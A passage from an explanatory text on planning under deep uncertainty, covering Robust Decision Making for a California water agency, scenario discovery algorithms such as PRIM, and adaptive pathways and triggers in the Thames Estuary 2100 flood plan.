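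The effect of the results on the agency's decisions is also hard to establish. Lempert reported in 2008 that they helped it decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term, monitor performance and adapt later. In the 2013 account, it chose faster recycling and more dry-year storage, with updates. Raucher and Raucher attribute the choice of water reuse and groundwater desalination to the RDM results, but also write that the additional analysis did not affect the final decision. Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager at the time, could not tell whether support for the plan had grown because of the findings or because a respected outsider had led the discussions.

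In the workshop surveys, participants strongly agreed that RDM gave them results they could use in planning, but strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain. After the last workshop, 40% thought bad climate outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had thought before. They may have learned how much a dry climate would harm the agency, but they may also have been influenced by the charts they saw, which contained only dry futures.

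The agency's main disappointment was that, once the analysis grew to more than 2,000 combinations of supply, demand, climate and management actions, the algorithm no longer found a small set of threats that managers could watch for. Raucher and Raucher report that the agency then returned to ordinary scenario planning, which was cheaper and easier. For the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016), however, it worked with RAND again, ran its water supplies through 106 climate scenarios and set out to find "a robust strategy" for "a deeply uncertain future".

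### How likely failure has to be

After the third step, the agency knows which futures would hurt it but not how probable they are. RDM analysts bring likelihood in at this point, by calculating how probable the failing futures would have to be for a hedge to be worth its cost. Let *C* be the cost of the hedge, which the agency pays whatever happens, and *A* the loss it avoids if a failing future arrives. If *p* is the probability of a failing future, the hedge pays on average when *p* × *A* is greater than *C*. The break-even probability is therefore

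*p\** = *C* / *A*

In an invented example, a storage scheme costs $60 million and would cut losses in the failing futures from $500 million to $100 million. It would avoid $400 million in losses, so *p\** is 60/400, or 15%. A manager who thinks failure is 20% likely and one who thinks it is 60% likely should both build it.

This is the same arithmetic as for the reservoir enlargement in the previous section, but waiting makes it more interesting. Suppose the agency could instead spend $10 million now on monitoring and design, and build only if the failing conditions appear. Building late costs $70 million and avoids only $300 million, because some shortages come first. In millions of dollars, the average net benefits compared with doing nothing are

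build now: 400*p* − 60

wait and watch: (300 − 70)*p* − 10 = 230*p* − 10

| Probability of a failing future | Build now | Wait and watch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$48 million | −$3 million | Do nothing |
| 20% | $20 million | $36 million | Wait and watch |
| 40% | $100 million | $82 million | Build now |

Waiting becomes worthwhile at about 4%, and building now becomes the better choice at about 29%. A manager who compared building only with doing nothing would build at 20%, even though waiting is better. These figures assume that monitoring never misses the failing conditions or raises a false alarm. They also depend on an implicit judgement about likelihood, because *A* is an average over many failing futures. If the analyst weights those futures equally but the most damaging ones are the least likely, *A* is too high and the hedge looks better than it is.

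In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, RAND used this kind of reasoning to test whether renewal would save taxpayers money. As Lempert and colleagues recount, analysts ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to cover. Renewal saved money over a wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded the opposite because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing toward uninsured losses. Almost any other level of compensation would have changed their answer. Lawmakers therefore only had to judge whether a future Congress would really leave the owners of destroyed buildings with nothing, not predict how much it would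 pay.

A water agency can do the same with its own beliefs. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, a RAND study of another Californian supplier, first presents the trade-offs among strategies, then shows how the agency's expectations about the conditions in which its plan fails could help it decide whether to add to the plan.

### How RDM differs from decision-scaling

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* groups RDM and decision-scaling as ways of designing robust plans with exploratory models. The two methods differ in what analysts vary. Decision-scaling analysts map a system's performance across climate conditions, then weight the map with projections. In a recent version by Arnold, Singh and Shipman (2025), the analyst samples changes in temperature and precipitation from the spread of climate models and reports the probability that the system will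 perform worse than it does today. RDM analysts start with candidate strategies and vary anything that might make those strategies fail. They can report a break-even probability and leave the reader to judge whether the true probability is above or below it.

The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which supplies imported water to the Inland Empire, applied RDM to its own plan. The climate changes under study caused failures only when they coincided with other problems, such as unexpectedly high demand or trouble maintaining other supplies. Raucher and Raucher report that the largest single threat was a significant loss of local water. A map that varied only temperature and rainfall, and assumed everything else went to plan, would have shown the system as safe.

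Including more uncertainties makes the failures harder to describe. Nobody can draw a map with six axes, so managers depend on an algorithm, which may not produce a short description, as happened in the Inland Empire. The analysis also takes more work. Metropolitan already had suitable models, and its planning manager said that starting from scratch would have been very expensive. Agencies in the region have still continued to pay for such studies. RAND tested Metropolitan's next plan in a study completed in 2020, and *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley* (Miro 2022) covers 1,872 futures for a nearby district.

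Decision-scaling also has the advantage of deliberately testing climates beyond those that models project. The Inland Empire team took its climate range from the projections, so it could not have found a failure outside that range. RDM does not require teams to limit the range in this way.

### Many objectives

The Inland Empire researchers compared nine strategies devised by people and judged them all by cost. Many-objective RDM, which Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, removes both restrictions. A search algorithm generates many strategies and scores each one separately on several objectives. It keeps the "non-dominated" strategies, meaning those that no other strategy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Analysts then stress-test these as in standard RDM.

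Lempert illustrates the method with an imaginary town beside a clean lake. New industry would bring jobs but might push pollution past an unknown tipping point. A strategy consists of four numbers, including the town's target for pollution and how sharply it tightens regulation once pollution exceeds the target. The analysts run the search three times, for three groups of residents with different priorities for the lake and the economy. They then measure how far each group's preferred strategy falls short by the other groups' standards. Because these strategies serve the egalitarian group poorly, the analysts add a new kind of strategy, in which the town regulates at a constant level until industry becomes clean enough, and search again for one that all three groups could accept. The residents can use the algorithm to see what they would give up under each compromise, but they still have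 to choose one themselves.

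## Scenario discovery: describing the futures in which a plan fails

In the third step of RDM, called scenario discovery, an algorithm searches a long table of model runs for a short description of the futures in which the strategy fails. Each row is one run and lists the value of every uncertain input, along with whether the strategy met its goals. A manager choosing a hedge needs a description like "the plan fails if rainfall drops by more than 10% and demand grows by more than 20%". The futures that fit the description make up the "scenario".

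RAND researchers published an early version of scenario discovery in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). In ordinary scenario planning, people first agree on a few driving forces and then work out what happens when these combine, as the Inland Empire team did with its four scenarios. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that narrowing so early discards plausible combinations before anyone has examined them. In scenario discovery, analysts calculate the consequences of all the inputs first and narrow them down afterwards. People with opposing views don't have to settle their differences beforehand, because the results show which differences matter to the plan.

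### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts usually describe the failing futures with a "box", which sets an upper or lower limit on a few inputs and leaves the rest free. With two inputs, the box is a rectangle on a chart. They judge it by three measures, two of which have exact definitions:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box

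Machine-learning researchers call these recall and precision. The third measure, interpretability, is how easily people can understand and use the description. It has no agreed formula, so analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs each box limits. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) repeats advice from 1997 to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties.

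Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. A box that contains all 1,000 has a coverage of 100% and a density of 20%, but it doesn't help the manager distinguish the futures in which the plan fails. A smaller box contains 250 futures, and the plan fails in 160 of them. Its coverage is 160/200, or 80%, and its density is 160/250, or 64%. Outside the box, the plan fails in 40 of 750 futures, or about 5%. Like the Inland Empire counts, these percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities.

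A tighter box might hold 100 futures, 90 of them failures, giving it a density of 90% but a coverage of only 45%. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, points out that no general formula combines the three measures, so people have to choose. If the hedge is cheap, a missed failure costs more than a false alarm, and the manager should prefer the wider box. If the box will be used to justify an expensive project, density matters more. Shorter descriptions are not always better. In two experiments with people who used such scenarios, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, found a preference for greater accuracy.

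### How PRIM finds a box

The most widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 for finding regions of a dataset with unusually high values. It starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly peels off a thin slice, often 5% or 10% of what remains. At each step, it tests a slice from the top and bottom of each numerical input's range and removes the one that leaves the highest density in the remaining box.

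If rainfall and demand growth are the only inputs in the water example, PRIM has four slices of 50 futures to choose from in the first round:

| Slice removed | Failures in the slice | Density of the remaining 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 driest futures | 34 | 17.5% |
| 50 wettest futures | 0 | 21.1% |
| 50 with the fastest demand growth | 25 | 18.4% |
| 50 with the slowest demand growth | 3 | 20.7% |

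PRIM removes the wettest futures and checks all four edges again. After 27 rounds, about 250 futures are left. The method is called "patient" because each step discards so little data that later steps can make up for a poor one. Once the peeling stops, PRIM tries adding slices back at the edges, a step called pasting, and keeps any that improve the box.

The analyst sees each box PRIM produces along the way as a point on a curve of density against coverage, and chooses one. If many failures remain outside the chosen box, the analyst can set aside the futures it contains and run PRIM on the rest to look for a second box.

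The peeling rule goes wrong when some inputs are categories, such as three possible types of water regulation. PRIM can only remove a category whole, which might take out a third of the futures at once. A large cut can raise density more than a thin slice simply because it is large, so PRIM favours it even if it discards many failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule, which Friedman and Fisher had suggested, that divides the gain by the amount of data lost:

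score = (density after − density before) / number of futures removed

This rule produced boxes with better coverage and density on 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain inputs of mixed types. It made almost no difference on a dataset with only numerical inputs. According to ter Horst and colleagues, few of the many proposed changes to scenario discovery have been widely adopted, but a revised peeling rule from this work is now the default in the most popular software.

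### Renewable energy in the United States

The best-known demonstration is Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), which examined a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. Its computer model came from a RAND study by Toman, Griffin and Lempert (2008), *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions*, which estimated the proposal's effects on carbon dioxide emissions and consumers' energy spending. That study had already concluded that spending could rise considerably without substantial innovation in renewable technology and biomass production. Bryant and Lempert wanted to know which combinations of conditions would make the policy very expensive.

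They varied nine uncertain inputs across 882 runs and counted the costliest 10% as failures. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the analysis on their data, with small numerical differences from the original article. In this version, 89 runs count as failures, and the chosen box limits four inputs:

| Input | Range tested | Limit in the high-cost box |
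|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | below 756 million tons |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | between −0.42 and −0.2 |
| Backstop price of biomass | $90 to $200 per ton | above $150 |
| Cost of producing biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit | above $73 |

The elasticity measures how much people cut their use of transport fuel when its price rises. At −0.2, a 10% price rise reduces demand by about 2%, and at −0.8 by about 8%. The backstop price is what additional biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. The combination makes economic sense because fuel producers need a lot of biomass to reach 25% if drivers hardly cut back, and they have to buy much of it at the backstop price if cheap biomass is scarce.

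The box holds 87 runs, of which 67 fail, a density of 77%. Those 67 make up 75% of all failures, which is the box's coverage. Across the whole dataset, 10% of runs fail. Five inputs play no part in defining the box, including both that describe the oil supply. Within the ranges tested, someone worried about very high costs should therefore look at biomass and drivers' behaviour before the oil market.

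### Patterns that arise by chance

PRIM tries so many slices that some will raise density by chance, especially when the box contains few runs. Bryant and Lempert used two tests to check for this, one of which reran PRIM on random subsets of the data and recorded how often it restricted the range of each input. In their results, reproduced in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016), PRIM restricted the range of biofuel production cost in 90% of the subsets, and that of each of the five unused inputs in 40% or less.

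The separation is not always this clear. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of slides that lists overfitting among PRIM's drawbacks, shows a resampling test with the same nine inputs. When the analysts picked boxes to match the original density, PRIM limited every input in at least 80% of the subsets, so the test could not distinguish the important inputs from the rest.

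The other test is whether a limit raises density by more than chance would. Without the limit on the cost of producing biofuel, the box in the tutorial holds 95 runs, 68 of them failures, a density of 72%. Adding the limit removes eight runs, one of which is a failure, and leaves 67 failures out of 87. If biofuel cost made no difference, each of the 87 would still have a 72% chance of being a failure, and 67 or more failures would turn up about 16% of the time. Bryant and Lempert's own figure was 19%. Both are well above the conventional 5% cutoff, so EMA Workbench drops the limit. For each of the other three limits, the figure is less than one in 100,000.

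The simpler box has 76% coverage and 72% density, so three conditions describe the failures nearly as well as four. In the tutorial, PRIM finds no acceptable second box among the remaining 787 runs. The 21 failures in those runs have no short description, like the unexplained expensive futures in the Inland Empire.

Bryant and Lempert call the result of this test a "quasi-p-value". It is only a rough guide, because PRIM has already searched the same runs for the limits that look best. A stricter check is to calculate coverage and density on runs that were not used to find the box, as *REDS* (2019) does when it compares algorithms.

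Even a real pattern can have more than one description. The tutorial also applies Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which splits the runs in two at the value of one input that best separates failures from successes, then repeatedly splits each part the same way. This produces eight boxes. The best has 61% coverage and 64% density, and adding the next best raises coverage to 83% but lowers density to 57%. CART uses demand elasticity and the backstop price, as PRIM does, but it never uses the supply of low-cost biomass. An analyst who had run only CART might have told Congress that this supply was unimportant.

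Because PRIM always takes the best next slice, it can also get stuck at a box that no single step improves, even when a quite different box would be better. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) addresses this by combining many PRIM runs, each on a random part of the problem. The 2018 slides instead suggest running PRIM separately on every combination of the important inputs and keeping the boxes that no other box beats.

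### Slanted boundaries

A box works well when each input has its own limit, as in "too dry and too expensive", but badly when a low value of one input can offset a high value of another. Suppose a water system fails whenever demand growth plus supply loss exceeds 30%. It fails if demand grows by 25% and supply falls by 10%, or if demand grows by 10% and supply falls by 25%, but it does not fail if both figures are 10%. On a chart of the two inputs, the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line, so any rectangle will either leave out some failing futures or include some safe ones.

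In *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations*, Dalal, Han and colleagues (2013) rotate the axes before running PRIM, so that a diagonal boundary becomes vertical or horizontal. They choose the rotation with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Each new axis is a mixture of the old inputs. In the example, the useful mixture is demand growth plus supply loss, which any water manager would understand. A mixture of ten inputs measured in dollars, degrees and years would be harder to explain. The method also applies a single rotation to the whole dataset, so it can't follow a boundary that slants in different directions in different places, and it works poorly with categorical inputs.

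Other researchers use logistic regression, which estimates the chance of failure as a smooth function of the inputs. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, it has the form

Pr(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂))

where the algorithm chooses *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to fit the runs. The analyst can then draw the line along which failure is, say, 50% likely, and this line can slant. It also shows how quickly the risk rises on the way to the line, which a box does not. ter Horst and colleagues consider it unclear so far how the method's benefits and drawbacks compare with PRIM's.

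Their own study, published in May 2026, tests a third remedy, decision trees that can split the data along slanted lines. Earlier comparisons had each used their own test problems, so ter Horst and colleagues built a set of artificial shapes for which the correct answer is known. They generated 10,000 points per shape and mislabelled some of those just outside the edge, because real models rarely produce a clean boundary. They compared PRIM, CART and a slanted-split method called HHCART(D) on a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees and on a barbell (two discs joined by a bar).

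| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Slanted tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Slanted tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Four slanted lines would have described the rectangle exactly, but the tree did not find them. Like CART, it picks the split that helps most at each step, without accounting for how the splits will fit together. On the barbell, it drew one large region around everything, defined by four inequalities that each mix both inputs. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM still appears to be the algorithm of choice. Their evidence is fairly narrow, since they compared the three algorithms on only two shapes, each with two inputs, and picked PRIM's boxes by hand. These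 results count against this particular tree more than against slanted boundaries in general.

Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing better inputs. In a study of the Colorado River that Lempert describes, RAND researchers and the US Bureau of Reclamation tested the current management plan in 24,000 futures. Whether the plan failed depended mainly on the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period. River flow already combines the effects of rainfall and temperature, so limits on flow can capture a boundary that would be diagonal on a plot of rainfall against temperature. Water managers also already measure flow.

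### What the analysts sampled and what they called failure

An algorithm can only describe failures that are in the table. In the renewable energy case, the high-cost box begins at a backstop price of $150 per ton. If Bryant and Lempert had tested prices only up to $140, none of their runs would have fallen in that box. PRIM would still have explained the costliest 10% of runs, but with other inputs. A reader could then have concluded that the backstop price was harmless, even though the analysts had not tested the harmful values.

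The example also shows the weakness of defining failure as the worst 10% of runs. A tenth of the runs will always count as failures, even if the country could easily afford all of them. An absolute limit, such as the Inland Empire's $3.75 billion, avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the number. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy modellers, recommends testing whether the boxes change with the threshold and checking that they make physical sense.

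Some methods don't rely on a single threshold. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* groups runs by several outcomes at once, so users don't need to agree on one limit or on how to weigh the outcomes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted PRIM to separate more than two groups in one analysis and tested it on 286 runs of a world economy model. The adapted version described some groups well, but it found no good box for one group that ordinary PRIM, applied to each group in turn, had captured almost completely. They call the results inconclusive.

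The number of runs limits what any algorithm can find. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, use a measure of how densely the runs fill the space of possible futures:

*J* = *n*^(1/*k*)

where *n* is the number of runs and *k* the number of inputs. If the runs formed a regular grid, *J* would be the number of different values tested for each input. The rule of thumb they cite, which its originators judged subjectively, is that *J* should be at least 1.5 to 3. The renewable energy study had 882 runs and nine inputs, so its *J* is 2.1. Raising it to 3 would take 19,683 runs. That is no trouble for a simple model, but it may be impossible for one that takes hours to run.

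Torres Lahoz and colleagues therefore add runs where they are most useful. After each application of PRIM, their algorithm chooses a new future inside the current box or on its border, then redraws the box. They use a fast statistical approximation of the model for these runs. They applied the method to the question of whether more greenery makes city residents less stressed. They built a model from people's emotional responses in an outdoor experiment in Lisbon, combined it with data on Copenhagen, and looked for the conditions in which extra vegetation fails to help. Stress was generally lower where there was more greenery, but dense building, crowding and personal traits such as extraversion could make greenery less effective. The thresholds for Copenhagen are reliable only to the extent that its residents react as people in Lisbon did. The sampling method may also miss a separate group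 of failures elsewhere, because the runs it adds around a known box mainly sharpen that box's edges.

*REDS* instead trains a machine-learning model on a small number of simulations, uses that model to label many more futures as failures or successes, and gives the enlarged table to PRIM. PRIM can then work from far fewer simulations, but any mistake in the machine-learning model passes into the box.

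A box also applies only to the strategy that the analysts tested. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) note in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* that different policies can have significantly different vulnerabilities. If a water agency adds storage to its plan, the old description of the plan's failures is out of date. The Colorado River analysts therefore also tested strategies that add measures as the river's flow changes. These strategies worked in many of the futures in which the existing plan failed, but they also failed in a group of them. Lempert suggests that far more drastic policies may be necessary for that group.

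## Adaptive pathways: when to act before a threshold is reached

In the Inland Empire study, strategies that changed when reserves ran low avoided most of the failures, but the simulated agency could act as soon as it noticed a problem. A city can't build a flood barrier that quickly. After the North Sea flood of 1953, London took about 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the improved walls around it. For projects like this, planners need to know how far ahead of a failure to start and which options to keep open in the meantime. The methods for working this out are called adaptive pathways.

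### Measures that stop working

An adaptation tipping point is the condition at which a measure no longer meets its objective. Suppose a sea wall must keep out every storm tide except those with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. That standard is the wall's performance threshold, and the tipping point is the amount of sea-level rise at which the wall no longer meets it. Engineers can calculate the tipping point from the height of the wall and the size of the storms, without knowing when the sea will rise that far.

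Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, proposed joining measures into sequences, so that another measure takes over before the current one reaches its tipping point. Planners draw the sequences like a metro map. Each measure is a line along an axis of time or sea-level rise, ending at the measure's tipping point, and transfer points show where planners can switch lines. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes the finished plan as some initial actions, a set of long-term options, and signals for when to take up an option or reconsider. These signals resemble the signposts that RAND's Army planners used in the 1990s.

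An invented coastal town has four lines on its map:

| Measure | Cost | Fails at a sea-level rise of | Possible next measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wall | Already paid | 50 cm | Higher wall, barrier, relocation |
| Higher wall | £60 million | 90 cm | Barrier, relocation |
| Barrier across the river mouth | £200 million | 150 cm | Relocation |
| Moving homes inland | £500 million | No limit | None |

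The town could build the barrier now for £200 million, or raise the existing wall first and build the barrier later for a total of £260 million. The second option may still be better, because the town can invest the money it has not yet spent. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the higher wall postpones the barrier by 40 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, that reduces the barrier's cost from £200 million to about £51 million in present value, so the two steps together cost about £111 million. If the sea rose so fast that the higher wall lasted only ten years, postponing the barrier would save £58 million, slightly less than the £60 million cost of raising the wall.

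The map also helps planners notice lock-in, which occurs when an earlier choice makes a later one impossible or very expensive. If the town lets developers build up against the wall, it loses the space to widen the base and can no longer take the cheapest line on the map. Every new house behind the wall also makes relocation more expensive.

### From a tipping point to a trigger

A trigger is an observed value that calls for action early enough for the action to work. Suppose the town has chosen to go straight to the barrier, which takes 15 years to build. It also needs five years to detect the signal and make a decision, so the lead time is 20 years. The trigger is then

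trigger level = failure level − (rate of rise × lead time)

At 1 cm a year, the sea rises 20 cm during the lead time, so the town has to start when the rise reaches 30 cm. At 0.5 cm a year, it can wait until 40 cm.

| Rate of rise | Trigger | Year the sea reaches the trigger | Year the wall fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm a year | 40 cm | 80 | 100 |
| 1 cm a year | 30 cm | 30 | 50 |
| 2.5 cm a year | 0 cm | Now | 20 |

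The failure level is 50 cm in every row, but setting the trigger requires a forecast of how fast the sea will rise during the next 20 years. If the town assumes half a centimetre a year and the true rate is 1 cm, it starts building the barrier in year 40 and finishes in year 60, ten years after the wall has failed. If it makes the opposite mistake, it finishes the barrier 20 years before it needs one, which wastes money but doesn't cause flooding.

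This forecast is still easier than the one in a top-down study. The town needs a rate of rise for the next two decades, not a sea level for 2100, and it can revise the estimate as measurements come in. The forecast matters even less when the lead time is shorter. With a lead time of five years, the two triggers would be 45 and 47.5 cm, and choosing the wrong one would do the town little harm.

Sea level also suits this kind of planning better than most climate variables do, because it rises slowly and scientists expect it to keep rising under every emissions scenario. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) summarises a study led by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol, which projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around British coasts by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. A wall that fails at 50 cm will therefore almost certainly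 fail eventually, though the date is uncertain. In the Inland Empire, rainfall could go up or down, so a trigger based on it might start an expensive project just before a drought ended.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) turned the same arithmetic into a procedure for the Thames. For each cause of flood risk, planners choose a measurable indicator, find the threshold value at which they must intervene, list the possible interventions and estimate the lead time for each. They then project the recorded values forward until they cross the threshold, and count back by the lead time to find the latest date for a decision. Because the projection is uncertain, they draw a band around it and decide early enough to allow for that. Someone has to choose the width of the band, and a wider band means spending money sooner.

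Ramsbottom and Reeder also worked through an imaginary update in which water levels rose faster than expected. The decision to raise the walls downriver of the barrier moved 15 years earlier, from 2030 to 2015, and the decision to close off the river with a barrage moved 30 years earlier, from 2120 to 2090.

### The plan for the Thames

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the resulting plan, Thames Estuary 2100, with its partners in 2012. The estuary's defences include 330 km of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. These defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

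Operators leave the gates open on most days so that ships can pass, and close them when they expect a tide to overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides will more often be high enough to require a closure. More closures leave engineers less time for maintenance, which makes the gates more likely to fail in a storm. The Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average (Ramsbottom and Reeder had worked with 70). To keep closures within that limit, the owners of the upstream walls have to raise their walls so that operators can let higher tides through.

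The Thames Barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but at some sea level it will be too low to do so. The walls downstream have to hold back storm tides without the barrier.

The Agency has fixed in advance how high each defence must be in each phase, and changes only the dates. It checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, barrier closures, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. It reviews the whole plan every ten years.

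The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), prepared for the plan's first full review, reported that the sea at Southend, near the river's mouth, had risen an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but 3.6 mm a year since 1990. For its new dates, however, the Agency chose the highest official projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the rest would require an average of almost 13 mm a year. Over a lead time of 20 years, a wall would lose 7 cm of its margin at the recent rate and 26 cm at the projected average. Much of the plan's caution therefore comes from this projection, although the threshold heights do not depend on one.

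The review, which the Agency completed in 2023, changed three of the main dates:

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The first upstream deadline moved by 15 years largely because of a new simulation. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that it generates many possible futures and counts the closures in each, accounting for storm surges, river flow, the accuracy of tide forecasts and tidal cycles that last several years. Closures could peak with one of these cycles well before their long-term average became a problem.

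The date for deciding on the barrier moved for a different reason. The sea-level projections still pointed to 2070, but the Agency now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction, up from 20. It also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Planners had underestimated how long their own work would take, and that kind of error moves a trigger just as much as an error in the sea-level projections.

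The 2012 plan had favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream. The review found the costs and benefits of the alternatives so close that the Environment Agency kept all seven open. The Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* states that current projections cannot yet justify the most expensive ones, which have locks for ships and a second set of gates. The Agency nevertheless expects to need such a barrier by 2120, whichever option it picks first.

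In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because operators are closing it more often than expected (Greenwich Wire, 2026). The IET, a British engineering institution, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion. The earlier dates reflect wear, whereas the 2070 deadline marks when the barrier becomes too low.

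If the officials are right, the decision is already urgent, because counting back 30 years from a date between 2050 and 2060 gives one between 2020 and 2030. *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. Even at 20 years, a barrier chosen in 2040 would not be working until 2060.

### Signals that come too late

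The number of closures may be a poor indicator of when to act, even though the limit is itself a number of closures, because it varies so much from year to year. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, 24 in the year from mid-2000 and 20 in the year from mid-2002. These three years account for almost half of the nearly 200 closures up to early 2021, and most other years had five or fewer. The Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. A planner who waited for one might still not have seen it when the limit was only a few years away.

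The Agency responds by monitoring mean sea level, which is much less erratic, and calculating the closures that will follow from it, though the result depends on the simulation. According to *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, the Financial Times reported that the barrier had closed more than 220 times in total and that officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. The two totals suggest only four or five closures a year since early 2021, so the forecast of an increase must be based mainly on modelling. If 50 is meant as an average, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

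No trigger can help when conditions change by more than the remaining margin within the lead time. If the sea rises 2.5 cm a year, the town's trigger is today's sea level, and if it rises any faster, the town should already have started. The Met Office and Bristol study includes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which unstable ice sheets raise the sea around Britain by more than 15 metres by 2300, an average of over 5 cm a year. The same limit applies to the triggers that AI companies have tied to their models' abilities.

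Ramsbottom and Reeder acknowledged that changes "may not show in monitoring results until it is too late". They recommended staying in close contact with the scientists who study future change, so that planners can act on a warning before the change appears in tide gauge records. They also proposed doing some design work early, building new walls on foundations that can carry a higher wall later, and designing barriers that engineers can convert into a barrage. These measures shorten the lead time or make the next step cheaper, but they don't remove the need to build. Hall, Harvey and Manning assessed London's needs up to 2300 in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, and found that plausible sea-level rise would call for a new barrier, higher walls and high-volume pumping together.

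### Triggers that nobody acts on

A trigger is useful only if someone with money and authority responds to it. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's more than 3,000 fixed defences, or 39% by length, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the Agency do the work itself and bill an owner who refuses, but further out it has no express power to make owners maintain their walls. Over about five years to 2021, the share of defences in their target condition fell from 98.6% to 97.5%, just below the goal of 98%. The Agency responded by prioritising repairs to the substandard defences it owns and promising to work with the other owners.

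Some planned actions also harm people who can object. In 2035, the Agency intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods to save it for storm tides, which will increase the flood risk in parts of west London. It has promised to work with residents on other protection. If residents persuade a future government to delay the change, the barrier will keep closing more often and wear out sooner.

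The Netherlands has tried to make such delays harder. Its Delta Programme covers flood protection and fresh water for the whole country, and uses adaptive pathways like those Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated with the Rhine delta. By law, a government-appointed Delta Commissioner draws up a yearly proposal, which the government sends to parliament. A dedicated fund pays for the work, a group of experts watches for signals that the plan needs changing, and the government reviews the main decisions every six years. Parliament can still cut the budget or ignore a signal, but it must do so in public. The work can also be slow. Climate Change Post notes that the dikes, dams and storm barriers the Dutch began after the 1953 flood took about half a century to complete.

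### Keeping the options open

The Thames plan depends on land as much as on money. Most of the floodplain is already built up, and the number of homes in the plan's area grew by 17% between 2009 and 2021. A new port can also close off options. Ramsbottom and Reeder warned in 2008 that the port then proposed at Shellhaven, now London Gateway, would need free access for ships, which would affect any barrier or barrage further out.

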